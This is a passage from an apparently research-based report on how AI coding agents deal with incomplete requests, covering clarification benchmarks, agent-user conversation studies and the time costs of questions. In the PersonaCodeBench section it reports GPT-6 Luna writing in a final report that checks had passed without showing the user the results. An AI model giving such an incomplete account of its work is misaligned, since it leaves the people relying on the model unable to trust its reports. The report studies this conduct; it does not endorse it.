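Real requests leave things out even when researchers haven't removed anything. In *SWE-RPG*, Zhou, Chong and colleagues (2026) collected 163 requests from 31 software projects and kept their original wording. They then examined the discussion, the tests and the code that the project eventually accepted, and found an average of 4.5 implicit requirements per task. For example, one user reported that importing tab-separated files removed spaces that the program should have kept, but didn't mention that imports of comma-separated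 files had to stay as they were.

Agents in this test had nobody to ask. A language model read the record of each run and judged whether the agent had taken each implicit requirement into account. People agreed with 96% of a sample of 50 judgements. The tests used the agents Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode with six models from 2026, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra. On average, the agents resolved 31.5% of the tasks, and the best combination, OpenCode with Kimi K3, resolved 49.7%.

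Depending on the combination, 24.5% to 46.0% of all runs failed mainly because the agent missed a requirement, and 5.5% to 17.8% failed mainly because of a faulty plan. The method is somewhat biased towards missed requirements because it attributes each failure to the earliest stage at which the run went wrong, and understanding the request is the first stage. Agents were best at recognising the purpose and scope of a change. They were worse on interfaces, code structure and the meaning of stored data, where Codex covered only 41.9% of the implicit points.

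The software around the model also affected how often runs failed because of missed requirements. Codex and Claude Code resolved almost the same share of tasks when both used DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but missed requirements caused 26.4% of Codex's runs to fail and 40.5% of Claude Code's. A company may be able to reduce this kind of failure without changing models.

A missed requirement in *SWE-RPG* doesn't always mean the agent needed to ask a person. The agent could have found some of the missed requirements in the project. Others may reflect choices that the developer of the accepted code made and another developer might have made differently. The benchmark doesn't distinguish between these two kinds, so its results don't show how many failures the agent could have avoided by asking and how many by searching more carefully.

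*SLR-Eval* (2026) comes closer to the case in which the manager never thought of the detail. Agents review real software specifications for deficiencies, and the benchmark draws on discussions in which experts found problems that led to important changes.

### Which failures newer models have reduced

Some newer models raise more of the gaps than their predecessors. Across both kinds of task in HiL-Bench, GPT-5.5 resolved 53% of the blockers, up from 25% for GPT-5.4. But Claude Opus 4.7 resolved 50%, about the same as Opus 4.6 at 49%. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as readier to ask than its predecessors, which fits its results in PersonaCUABench, where it asked in a larger share of runs than any other model.

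The increase from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 could mean that the newer model notices more gaps, or that it asks about gaps the older one noticed but did not ask about. Telling which is true requires reading the agents' reasoning, and the HiL-Bench classification covers only GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3 Codex, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. There is no good evidence yet on whether later models are less likely to notice a problem and continue without asking.

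Models have improved less at choosing what to ask. In *HiL-Bench*, 53% of GPT-5.4's questions were relevant, and the share was the same for GPT-5.5. In *PersonaCUABench*, GPT-6 Astra asked 158 questions, more than any other model, but only 15% of them concerned something the user had omitted. Claude Opus 5.5 asked 122, 27% of which concerned an omission. A company that switches to a model that asks more should expect it to raise some decisions that older models would have made silently, but also to ask many questions it could have answered by rereading the request.

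The results also depend heavily on the task. In HiL-Bench, Claude Opus 4.7 resolved 63% of the blockers in the database queries but only 35% of those in the software changes. Neither figure predicts how many gaps an agent would raise in a manager's request, because the benchmark excludes gaps that an agent could fill by guessing, and a manager's request usually has gaps of both kinds.

None of these tests covers the decisions in the bookings export well. ClarEval and ClarifyCodeBench use small, self-contained programs, with no existing database and no decision about where the code runs. The database tasks in HiL-Bench require the agent to read data, not to change how a company stores it. *Ambig-SWE* uses problem reports from 12 Python projects and gives no separate results for runtimes, dependencies or migrations. *SWE-RPG* comes closest. Its tasks average about one implicit requirement about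 an interface and 0.7 about "technical context", but it doesn't report how many of those involve a new package or a change to live data.

Most of the scores also count every gap equally, so an agent loses as much for missing a display format as for missing a decision it can't undo. No test here gives an agent a table with five years of old bookings and checks whether it asks what to do with them before the first email goes out.

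## How much answers improve the software

Suppose the agent asks the manager about the old bookings and gets an answer. How much the answer improves the export depends on whether the agent would have guessed correctly anyway and whether it can build what the manager describes. Researchers can measure the effect by giving agents the same tasks with and without answers, then testing the software.

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this with 100 tasks based on real jobs from the freelance marketplace Upwork. Each job had paid at least $4,000 and produced at least 20 messages. GPT-6 Astra extracted 512 requirements for the finished software, about five per task, from the opening requests and the conversations that followed. Two reviewers with industry experience checked that the requirements and the tests agreed.

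Each task has five steps:

1. The agent receives an incomplete request and a workspace, which may contain some working code. It can read the files but can't write any software yet.
2. It puts questions to a simulated client, which knows the complete requirements but answers only what the agent asked. If the agent requests the whole specification, the client tells it to choose a topic.
3. Another model, the supervisor, checks each draft reply and sends it back if it is wrong, incomplete or too revealing. The agent sees only the approved version.
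4. The agent decides when it has asked enough. After that, it can't ask anything else.
5. Two separate runs start from the same conversation. In one, the agent writes the software. In the other, it takes a written test on what the client wants.

The runs have to be separate because the written test reveals requirements. An agent asked which cancellations qualify for a refund, for example, would learn that some don't.

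The supervisor sent back the draft replies to 561 of 4,418 questions. Revision corrected a wrong reply in 46.0% of those cases and made a right one wrong in 2.9%. The agents therefore received more careful answers than most clients would give.

A task counts as passed only if the software passes every test. GPT-6 Astra passed the most tasks (67%), followed by Claude Opus 5 (63%) and Claude Fable 5.1 (60%). The other six models passed between 39% and 57%.

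### Luna and Flash with and without answers

To find out what the questions contributed, Li and colleagues ran two of the less expensive models under three conditions. In the first, the agent could not ask questions. In the second, it could ask as usual, and in the third, it could read the complete requirements at the start.

| Model | What it had to go on | Tasks passed | Single requirements met |
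|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | The incomplete request | 6% | 37.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Answers to its own questions | 49% | 82.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | The complete requirements | 75% | 93.2% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | The incomplete request | 5% | 36.0% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | Answers to its own questions | 39% | 77.8% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | The complete requirements | 71% | 91.1% |

Having all the information raised Luna's success rate by 69 percentage points. Luna gained 43 of those points by asking questions. It failed a quarter of the tasks even with every requirement, and no question to the client could have prevented those failures. Flash gained 34 of a possible 66 points by asking, and failed 29% of the tasks even with complete requirements. With only 100 tasks, these figures are imprecise. The 95% interval for Luna's gain from asking runs from 33 to 53 points.

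Luna with complete requirements passed more tasks than GPT-6 Astra after asking questions, although Astra cost about 50 times as much per task in the main test. Astra would probably have improved with complete requirements too, but Li and colleagues didn't test that. Writing a better specification may be a cheaper way for a company to improve results than paying for a stronger model.

As in HiL-Bench, one miss is enough to fail a task, so the last few requirements are especially valuable. Complete requirements raised the share of single requirements that Luna met by only 10.5 points, but the share of tasks it passed by 26. The arithmetic is simple if every task has five requirements and the agent meets each one independently:

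- at 82.7% per requirement, it passes 0.827⁵ = 39% of tasks
- at 93.2%, it passes 0.932⁵ = 70%

This scoring also makes guessing look worse than it was. Luna met more than a third of the requirements without asking anything. If a client could easily point out one missing feature afterwards, a wrong guess would do less harm than the 6% suggests.

### Tasks in which guessing fails

Li and colleagues designed these tasks so that an agent would need to ask. They withheld the documents that describe how to call the finished program, what inputs it accepts and what its output looks like, although the tests depend on those details. A sensible refund program could therefore fail a test because one field has the wrong name. The starting files meet none of the 512 requirements. The researchers also chose jobs with long client conversations, which probably had more to clarify than most.

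That is a reasonable way to test whether agents can interview a client, but it means the 43 points don't estimate what questions would add to an ordinary request. In an existing project, an agent can often find the field names in the code.

RealSWE gives a very different figure. Kim and colleagues rewrote the descriptions of 381 tasks from two standard benchmarks to contain only what real users usually provide, and the agents had nobody to ask. Across seven models, the share of tasks solved fell by an average of 6.4 percentage points, with drops of 9.1 points for bug fixes and 3.7 for new features. *Ask or Assume?* found an improvement of similar size, about eight points, when a second agent looked for missing information.

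RealSWE may understate the loss for some requests. Its rewritten descriptions averaged 1,417 characters, whereas the manager typed ten words. Models may also have learned the omitted details from the public originals. However, the seven models don't include the strongest available, which might be better at filling the gaps.

The bookings export shares something with both experiments. As in RealSWE, the agent can learn from the project how the company stores times and sends email. But if the accounts team's software requires a column called "net_amount", the agent won't find that in the project, and a sensible guess will fail, as it would in *SWE-Clar*.

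### What a bug report or feature request most needs

Kim and colleagues also tested four models with one kind of information removed at a time. The results show which kind an agent would gain most by learning.

For bug fixes, the most valuable information to add was the behaviour the user wanted. Removing it lowered the success rate by 8.0 points on average, with a drop of between 7.1 and 8.9 points for every model. Removing the steps to reproduce the bug, the details of the user's computer and other background information lowered it by only 1.8 points in total, a drop that could be due to chance.

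A user who writes "this crashes on empty input" has described the failure but not the fix they want. The program could return an empty result, show an error message or ask for the input again. An agent can often reproduce the crash by itself, but it can't tell from the crash which of these the user wants.

A request for a new feature usually already describes the desired behaviour. The most useful addition to these requests was the reason for wanting the feature. Without it, the models lost an average of 3.4 points. This result is less certain because the effect was clear for only one of the four models, DeepSeek V4 Flash, which lost 7.1 points. The others lost between 1.8 and 2.8.

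Kim and colleagues kept the description of the failure in every version, so they measured what else was worth adding once the agent knew what had gone wrong. Their results therefore need not conflict with those of Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig, who found that error messages and other details of the failure mattered most.

Rewriting a formal report in a casual style, with the same information, made no consistent difference, so the manager doesn't need to write like an engineer. Adding "so they can close the books each month" to the request would probably help more, because the agent would know that somebody will add up the figures by month and would have a reason to ask when the month ends.

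### When the agent has been told

An answer has no effect if the agent misunderstands it, forgets it or can't turn it into working code. The written test in *SWE-Clar* helps separate these failures.

When the agents stopped asking questions, the client had fully explained only 33.6% to 53.7% of the requirements hidden from the agents at the start, depending on the model. These averages exclude conversations with an unusually high or low number of questions. Agents could still meet some of the remaining requirements because they had heard part of the answer or could work out what was needed from the files.

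Misunderstanding was less common. On the written test, agents gave wrong answers for 2.8% to 6.4% of the requirements that the client had fully explained, and incomplete answers for another 2.4% to 14.9%. Luna had the highest share of incomplete answers. In one task, it described how a filter should work but not what should happen when nothing matched. Its program handled that case correctly, so an incomplete answer doesn't always mean the program will be wrong.

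Conversely, for 6.1% to 7.8% of all requirements, the agent explained the rule correctly but then wrote code that broke it. In one case, Luna explained that the program should reject a badly formed history but accept a valid empty one. Luna's code first converted every input into a list, so an invalid empty record became a valid empty list and the program accepted it. Li and colleagues suggest that agents should turn each clarified requirement into a concrete check that they can run against the code.

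A larger experiment also found that agents can collect answers and use them poorly. In *ICAE-Bench*, Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026) derived 480 tasks in 12 programming languages from open-source projects. For each project, they wrote a full specification, averaging 6,764 tokens (the word fragments a model reads), and a vague request, averaging 276. Agents started with the vague request and could ask a simulated user up to 16 questions.

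Claude Opus 4.8's programs passed 38.2% of test cases overall, the highest rate of any model. This rate isn't comparable with Astra's 67% in *SWE-Clar*, which is a share of whole tasks. No model passed every test case on more than 13 of the 480 projects. GPT-5.5 uncovered more of the hidden requirements than Opus 4.8 (73.7% compared with 69.6%) but passed slightly fewer test cases.

On 50 of the smaller projects, Peng and colleagues gave the models the vague request and every answer the simulated user could have provided, so the models didn't need to ask. Four of the six models, including GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, still did better with the full specification. It contained the same facts, but the models didn't have to assemble them from a list of separate answers.

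Luna probably missed some of the 26 points in *SWE-Clar* because of questions it never asked, and some because it had to work from scattered replies instead of one coherent document. An agent could reduce the second kind of loss by writing the answers up as a specification before it starts coding, as Anthropic suggests doing after an interview.

Examples that the agent could run made a much bigger difference. In the usual version of the test, an agent can get sample inputs and outputs by asking for them. When Peng and colleagues put the same samples in the workspace as test files, GLM-5.1's overall rate rose from 37.4% to 61.8%. It uncovered slightly fewer of the hidden requirements, but it could run the samples immediately and fix whatever failed. Part of the gain came from the samples being among the scored cases, but the rate also rose on the other cases.

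The result comes from one model on the 50 smaller projects, but it suggests that the manager should ask the accounts team for a file that their software already accepts. The agent could compare its own export with that file after every change, which it can't do with a sentence about column names.

### How much depends on the agent's own questions

A simulated user that has every answer may still be of little use to an agent that doesn't ask. *Dialogue-SWEBench* (King and Flanigan, 2026) measured this by changing how the agent conducted the conversation while keeping the models, problems and simulated user the same.

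King and Flanigan rewrote 500 problem reports as short opening messages without the key details. A simulated user knew the full report. They compared three agents. The first, standard OpenHands, could message the user but rarely asked for information. The second was told to resolve ambiguities by asking. The third, which they designed, begins by listing what it needs to know for that kind of problem. For a bug, the list might include the current behaviour, the expected behaviour and the steps to reproduce it. The agent marks each missing item "unknown" and tries to fill it in before writing code.

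| Model | Standard agent | Agent told to ask | Agent with a list of unknowns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 34.3% | 54.2% | 58.8% |
| GPT-5 | 47.5% | 54.6% | 58.0% |
| Devstral 2 Small | 26.8% | 42.2% | 38.6% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 23.2% | 25.4% | 32.3% |

With the list, GPT-5-mini solved 24.5 percentage points more of the problems than it did as a standard agent, and slightly more than GPT-5 did. It could make up for weaker coding by finding out more about the problem. These are 2025 models, and newer ones may ask more readily without special instructions.

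King and Flanigan then tested whether the answers themselves caused the improvement. They reran the agent with the list on 50 of the problems, but this time every message to the user got the reply that the user wasn't available. GPT-5-mini's success rate fell from 68% to 40% and GPT-5's from 58% to 44%, while the other two models' rates fell by 10 and 12 points. With only 50 problems, each one changes a success rate by two percentage points.

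Asking more questions didn't always help. In one case the right fix was to raise an error when the input was invalid, which an experienced programmer could have done in under 15 minutes. GPT-5-mini asked two useful questions and got it right. GPT-5 sent a long list of questions, and the user answered only two, skipping the one about invalid input. GPT-5 didn't ask it again and wrote a program that ignored invalid input.

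Peng and colleagues saw a similar limit when they varied the number of questions that GLM-5.1 could ask. It passed 22.9% of the test cases with 8 questions, 37.4% with 16, and 34.4% with 24, though the last difference may be chance. The share of requirements it uncovered rose from 57.9% with 8 questions to 71.4% with 24, but the additional requirements it uncovered when allowed 24 questions instead of 16 brought no visible improvement in its code.

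### Asking first or asking throughout

Real clients seem to explain most things early. Li and colleagues looked at when each requirement first appeared in the original Upwork conversations. In conversations where clients added requirements after the opening request, an average of 69.2% of those additions came in the first quarter of the time between the first and last messages.

This somewhat supports having a long conversation at the start, but the dates don't show when the freelancer began programming. The first quarter of a job with eight milestones could easily include an early version of the software, and some clients may have thought of a requirement only when they saw that version. About three in ten of the later requirements also came up after the first quarter.

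Li and colleagues also directly tested the order of asking and coding. Luna and Flash attempted the same 100 tasks again, but could now alternate between asking questions and writing code without limit.

| | Luna, questions first | Luna, questions throughout | Flash, questions first | Flash, questions throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks passed | 49% | 26% | 39% | 13% |
| Score on the written test | 71.8% | 59.0% | 73.2% | 50.9% |

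The size of the difference is surprising, because an agent that can ask at any time could ask everything first. Luna passed 30 tasks only when it had to ask first, and 7 others only when it could keep asking. Both models also understood what the client wanted less well when they could keep asking. Li and colleagues suggest that the agents confused their earlier assumptions with the newer answers. The agents may also have started coding too soon and based their next questions on the code. Both models were inexpensive, and a stronger one might make better use of the freedom to ask at any time.

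Stronger models do have trouble when requirements come out at the user's pace. *SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) turned 75 fully described tasks into conversations. Its simulated user opens with a vague request, inspects the agent's code as it develops, and adds requirements one at a time. GPT-5.5 solved 48.0% of the tasks from the full description and 24.7% in conversation. Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 50.7% to 26.7%, at more than twice the cost.

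By the end, both models had addressed over 90% of the goals on average, so they had usually heard the requirements and tried to meet them. A language model labeled the causes of 287 failures. About a third of the labels were for technical bugs, and another third were for requirements that the user had mentioned but the agent never carried out. About 14% were for misunderstandings and bad assumptions, and only about 12% were for requirements that the user had never mentioned.

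Raghavendra and colleagues modelled this user on senior developers who criticise details and add requirements as they go. With a more neutral user, who gave the requirements when asked, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 each solved 29.3% of tasks. That was a few points better than with the critical user, but far below their results with the full description. Getting the requirements sooner in the conversation did not make up for lacking a complete written specification.

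A late answer can still help. Software repairs are an exception to the general finding stated by Gulati and colleagues, that information supplied after the midpoint of a task does more harm than never supplying it. The earlier figures showed this for a missing goal, and it also holds for other kinds of information. When the missing piece was an input, such as which data to use, the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeded was 63% if the agent never received it, 75% if it arrived after 90% of the work, and 100% if it arrived after 10%. For a missing rule or limit, the figures were 56%, 68% and 81%. Each figure is based on only 24 to 35 combinations of model and task.

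The agent in that experiment didn't have to work out what to ask or keep track of a long series of changes, whereas the agents in *SWE-Clar* and *SWE-INTERACT* had to do both. A late answer can therefore be useful even though conversations throughout the job tend to go badly.

Agents that can choose when to ask often ask later than they should. Gulati and colleagues also observed three models in 300 sessions of simulated office work in which the agent could ask at any time. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23% of its sessions, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

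Corrections during the work are harder to evaluate. In *SWE-Together*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 109 tasks from real coding sessions, with a simulated user who steps in when the agent's progress calls for it. Their correction score counts each explicit correction as 1 and each hint as 0.2. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 63% of the tasks with a score of 1.38, while MiniMax 2.7 passed 40% with a score of 2.17. Across the seven models, those that passed more tasks tended to have lower correction scores, with a correlation of −0.92.

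Weaker agents make more errors for the user to correct, so corrections may help even if the agents that receive more of them do worse. Wu and colleagues didn't run the agents without the user, so their results can't show how many of the passes depended on the feedback. They also say that their tasks include few ambiguous requests. The best choice of model may also depend on the user. When Kim, Wu and Kim (2026) replayed 89 real sessions with other agents in *SWE-WhatIf*, the best model varied with how users specified and developed what they wanted.

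On balance, an agent should ask the questions it can foresee in a separate stage before it writes any code, especially if it is a less capable model. The evidence doesn't justify banning later questions, because some gaps appear only when the agent looks at the data, and a late answer can still save a task. Problems seem to arise when the agent mixes asking and coding without keeping a clear record of what has changed.

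For the bookings export, the agent would first settle the time zone, the old bookings and the file format with the manager, and write the answers into one short specification. If it finds halfway through that 40 bookings have no price, it should ask what to do with them, because neither the manager nor the agent could have raised this at the start. When the manager replies that these were free trials and belong in the file at zero, the agent should add that to the specification, write a test with one such booking, and check its existing code against both.

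## What questions cost people, and how well people answer them

The manager can type a reply about the free trials in a few seconds, but may first have to look up the 40 bookings or ask a colleague, and then has to return to whatever the question interrupted. Tests with simulated users don't measure this extra time and interruption, because a simulated user has no other work and usually already has the answer. Records of real use show how often agents ask and what they ask for.

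### When Claude Code stops

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic also had Claude group the reasons it stopped in a sample of 500,000 turns, where a turn is the work the agent does between one user message and the next.

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share of stops |
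|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To obtain missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Only the first and third reasons, which together account for 48% of stops, are clearly about choices the request left open. Another 33% of stops are for errands, such as running a test or finding a password, which take the user's time but don't require their opinion.

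Anthropic warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that features such as plan mode may affect how often it asks. The figures also don't show whether an answer changed what Claude built. Claude could perhaps have made some of the choices between approaches equally well without asking.

Users also interrupt the agent, most often to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). The agent might have gotten some of that information sooner by asking a good question.

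People supervise differently as they gain experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without any manual approval about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. But interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among new users to around 9% among experienced ones. Anthropic attributes this to experienced users watching for problems instead of approving each step, though they may also be attempting harder tasks. A manager requesting a first export does not yet have the experience to spot those problems.

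Anthropic also estimated that only 0.8% of agents' actions were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. This figure comes from nearly a million individual actions, about half of them in software engineering, by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. Claude classified the actions from their context, and it couldn't always tell a real action from a test.

A small share of actions can still affect many tasks. If an agent takes 125 actions to build the bookings export and only one of them, sending the email, is irreversible, that is 0.8% of its actions. At that rate, asking before every irreversible action would probably require few questions, provided the agent recognised those actions.

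In newer data, Claude Code asked for clarification less often than users interrupted it, the reverse of what Anthropic had found. The current release of *SWE-chat* runs to September 2026 and contains almost 18,000 sessions from developers who publish their work with agents. Claude Code asked in about 3% of turns, and users interrupted it in 3.5% to 5.2%. The two datasets differ in users, dates and methods, so it isn't clear whether Claude has become less willing to ask.

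Users in *SWE-chat* pushed back after about 46% of prompts, or roughly 15 times for every clarifying question the agent asked. Questions could not have prevented all of those objections, because many were about code that didn't work. Still, most of the steering in these sessions came from users correcting the agent rather than answering its questions.

### What developers want to be asked

For *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who used coding agents in August and September. The respondents lived in 25 countries, though almost two-thirds were in the United States. Half used agents every day. The researchers recruited through social media, referrals and a paid survey service, so the sample doesn't represent developers in general.

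Of these developers, 57% wanted an agent to pause when its instructions were ambiguous, and 65% wanted it to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code. The most common reason for stepping in, selected by 65%, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction. Only 34% selected a risky or destructive command as a reason.

Among people who had stepped in because of a misunderstanding, 66% wanted the agent to pause when something was ambiguous, compared with 40% of the others. Some developers may come to value questions only after correcting several wrong guesses.

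How much freedom developers gave their agents depended more on the developer than on the activity. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in their ratings, while differences between activities such as testing and planning explained 2.1%. A single default for how often to ask is therefore unlikely to suit everyone, which supports Hedwig's approach of learning each developer's preferences.

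The survey recommends that agents confirm the goal and scope before starting, instead of only asking for approval of individual actions along the way. This would address the misunderstandings respondents complained about most, but the researchers have not tested whether it reduces them or how much extra work it creates.

### Lost time and broken attention

People have to spend time reading a question, finding the answer and replying, even if the agent keeps working in the meantime.

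Recovering from an interruption can take a developer longer than answering the question. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites research by Meyer and colleagues in which developers needed 10 to 15 minutes to recover from an on-screen interruption while fixing bugs, and 30 to 60 minutes during architecture and security work. The earlier time-zone example allowed only five minutes for a question.

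In that example, guessing lost 54 minutes on average, from a 30% chance of a 180-minute mistake. If the person answers correctly, the case for asking depends on what the question interrupts:

| Recovery time | Total lost by asking | Ask if the chance of being wrong is above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 minutes | 2.8% |
| 15 minutes | 20 minutes | 11% |
| 30 minutes | 35 minutes | 19% |
| 60 minutes | 65 minutes | 36% |

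In the last case, the agent should guess or, better, hold the question until the person is free. A manager reading email may need much less time to recover from an interruption than a developer doing a security review. Someone who has just typed a request may need almost no time, because they are still thinking about it. This is another reason to ask foreseeable questions at the start.

Grouping questions also saves time. If each of the manager's four questions takes five minutes to answer and each interruption takes another 30 minutes to recover from, asking them separately takes 140 minutes in total, compared with 50 if they are asked together.

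Good timing may matter to people even when there are few interruptions. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* also describes a study with 65 participants in which a programming assistant that accounted for what the developer was doing scored 90% on preference, compared with 47% for a persistent version.

An agent that never asks can still break a developer's concentration, because a developer who doesn't trust its guesses may keep stopping to check on it. A study that followed 17 developers across 4,910 tasks found that self-interruptions can be more disruptive than interruptions from outside.

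Checking the result also takes work. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 83% of developers said agents had reduced their workload, but 63% found at least half of the ten listed supervision activities very or extremely demanding. Developers most often gave that rating to understanding and reviewing code they had not written. A fair estimate of the work a question creates should therefore subtract any reviewing and correcting that the answer makes unnecessary.

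### Approval without reading

People can save time by answering without thinking, but then the agent learns little. The best evidence concerns permission prompts, not clarifying questions.

In the same survey, 64% of developers said they often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without close review. Careful code reviewers did this nearly as often as other developers, at 61% compared with 67%. Some of these approvals are sensible, since a familiar command may not need close review. The survey relied on developers' own accounts, and some may have been reluctant to admit the habit.

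Anthropic found that Claude Code users accept 97% of permission prompts, most of which are probably for safe commands. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the company replaced one prompt with a request to run a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after at least 50 earlier prompts.

The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so real users might catch more. But low stakes don't easily explain why the testers did worse as the prompts accumulated. The results also come from Anthropic, which published them to support making auto mode the default.

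Users treat plans differently from permission prompts, and reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. A plan gives them something to disagree with, though some rejections may only be requests for a small change. There is no comparable measurement for clarifying questions, but a question about the accounts team's months probably resembles a plan more than a permission prompt. If an agent asks dozens of such questions, each with a recommended answer, people may start to treat them like permission prompts.

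Interviews suggest that developers put more effort into planning a task with an agent than into watching it work or checking the result. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them at the researchers' own company. Many worked out a plan with the agent or broke the task into small pieces before it began, then rarely watched it work. When it finished, they often skimmed the result, treated passing tests as proof that the code was right, or assumed the agent had followed the plan; one said, "I just look at the plan".

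Another participant, however, read and approved every line of code that would join a larger system, because colleagues relied on them to know how it worked. The developers also gave agents fairly small tasks, which reduced the need to watch the agents.

Questions asked during planning reach people who work this way when they are paying the most attention. However, they may not check carefully for mistakes in the plan afterwards.

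### When the answer is wrong

Even an attentive person may not know the answer. Developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that they couldn't always tell in advance how much detail an agent needed, or turn a half-formed idea into a coherent request in the few seconds they spent typing it. One said that when the agent used an unfamiliar library, "I usually will have to trust the model". If asked to choose between two such libraries, that developer would probably pick whichever one the agent recommended.

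An answer like that can do harm. In the time-zone example without any recovery time, suppose the manager always accepts the recommended New York time, whatever the accounts team really does. Asking then loses 5 + 54 = 59 minutes on average, five more than guessing. The agent will also record New York time as the manager's decision, so nobody is likely to check it later, as they might a stated assumption.

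The question can survive a good deal of inattention. If the manager sometimes accepts the recommendation unread and otherwise answers correctly, the average loss from asking is:

5 + share accepted unread × 54 minutes

Asking is better than guessing as long as the manager accepts fewer than about 91% of such recommendations without reading them. If the manager also needs 30 minutes to recover from the interruption, the limit falls to about 35%.

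An "I don't know" option lets the manager avoid guessing. For an important question, the agent could also leave out its recommendation and show the manager the January 31 booking in two sample files.

People may also give an answer and later change their minds. In *SWE-chat*, users who changed their goals partway through accounted for 4.6% of sessions in which the agent wrote nearly all the code, and 8.0% of the others. These figures probably leave out some changes of mind, because each session was put into only one of four groups based on the user's behaviour. In Anthropic's data, changed requirements accounted for 5% of interruptions.

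People seem more often to discover what they want when something prompts them. In 23 of the 58 recorded tasks that Kim and colleagues examined for *SWE-WhatIf*, the user made at least one request only after a situation arose that prompted it, such as a review that suggested another change. The share may be unusually high, because the researchers chose sessions in which the user had objected to something the agent did. Still, even perfect opening questions could not have drawn out those requests, because the users did not have them yet.

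### Why simulated users are too cooperative

The experiments on agents asking questions mostly use simulated users, because people are expensive to recruit and can't repeat a task hundreds of times. *Position: Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) objects that models told to act like a human behave alike and cooperate too much.

The usual set-up encourages this because the simulated user's only job is to answer the agent from a list of requirements. Real users may never put some of their expectations into words, and they may change their minds during the task. The large gains from asking in *SWE-Clar* therefore show what careful, well-informed answers can achieve.

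Wang, Yang and colleagues doubt that longer instructions will solve the problem. They want simulated users to vary in their preferences, expertise and mistakes, and suggest training them on developers' public work and on records of real sessions with agents.

*SWE-WhatIf* starts from such records. For each session, a model works out what the user wanted, what would satisfy them, and what led them to raise or drop each request. The session can then run again with a different agent. After each of the new agent's turns, the simulated user takes three steps:

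1. It judges the work against what would satisfy the real user.
2. It updates which requests are still open and which new ones now apply.
3. It chooses what to say next and writes it in the real user's style.

Kim and colleagues compared this method with three others on 89 sessions. A language model scored each simulated reply from 0 to 100 on how closely it matched what the real user had written at that point. The researchers also replayed the sessions and looked for particular errors.

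| Simulated user | Similarity to the real reply | Replays in which it asked for something too early | Replays in which it stayed passive where the real user had stepped in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given a list of goals | 26.3 | 77.5% | 1.7% |
| *SWE-INTERACT* | 35.0 | 53.4% | 3.4% |
| *SWE-Together* | 51.3 | 12.9% | 96.1% |
| *SWE-WhatIf* | 53.2 | 33.1% | 5.6% |

In the first row, the simulated user was clearly too cooperative. When given a list of goals, it tended to state them all in its opening messages. The simulated user in *SWE-Together* stayed close to the recorded messages, but when the new agent did something unexpected, the user mostly accepted the result or told the agent to continue.

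*SWE-WhatIf* avoided both extremes better than the others, though its replies were still far from identical to the real ones. Sixteen people read replays of their own sessions and said 49% of the simulated replies sounded like them, 38% partly did and 13% didn't. Some found the simulated replies too formal, and three said the replies kept repeating a point they would have dropped.

The method is better suited to testing corrections than new questions, because the simulated user doesn't react to anything the recording gives no evidence about. If the original agent never asked about the time zone and the user never mentioned it, the simulated user has no reliable basis for an answer. The simulated user also reads everything the agent does, unlike the developers who told Dhanorkar and colleagues that they skim.

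*PersonaCodeBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tests agents with invented users who have different working conditions, such as a shop owner who can't install software and a manager who cares only about outcomes. Across 100 coding tasks, these users have 186 requirements beyond the original job, and they normally reveal them as the work progresses. An agent passes only if its code works and it meets every added requirement.

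GPT-6 Astra passed the most tasks, at 48%. GPT-6 Luna passed 19% with the invented users, 20% when it heard all their requirements at the start, and 45% with a neutral user instead. Hearing the requirements earlier made almost no difference in this single run, so Luna's difficulty seems to have been in meeting them. The drop from 45% to 19% is probably exaggerated, because the researchers used Luna to look for tasks that it could solve normally but failed with an invented user.

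Luna met the invented manager's added requirements in only 4 of 15 gradable attempts. In one of the others, the code worked, but Luna wrote in the final report that checks had passed and didn't explain how the manager could see each result. The manager of the meeting-room company similarly wouldn't be able to tell from "all tests pass" which month contains the January 31 booking.

These invented users differ in what they want and how they talk, but their requirements never change, and the controlling software doesn't let them add conditions for passing. The researchers acknowledge that satisfying a simulated user doesn't establish that a real person would be satisfied. The simulation can also create needless work. In one session, the simulated user asked three times for proof of a change the agent had already made, apparently because its view of the project showed no changes.

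### The missing experiment with real principals

Researchers have tested parts of the problem with people. In *ClarifyGPT*, participants answered questions about short programs, but they could see the expected outputs. *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (2026) is closer to ordinary work. Developers added features to an existing web application, using Claude Code for one task and Aporia for the other. Aporia is an assistant that draws attention to design decisions, and the study examined whether it helped developers discover and express them. But the researchers supplied the tasks, and comparing two complete assistants can't isolate the effect of asking a question. Fang and colleagues leave to future work how CONTRA's selective questions affect developers' effort and code quality over longer sessions.

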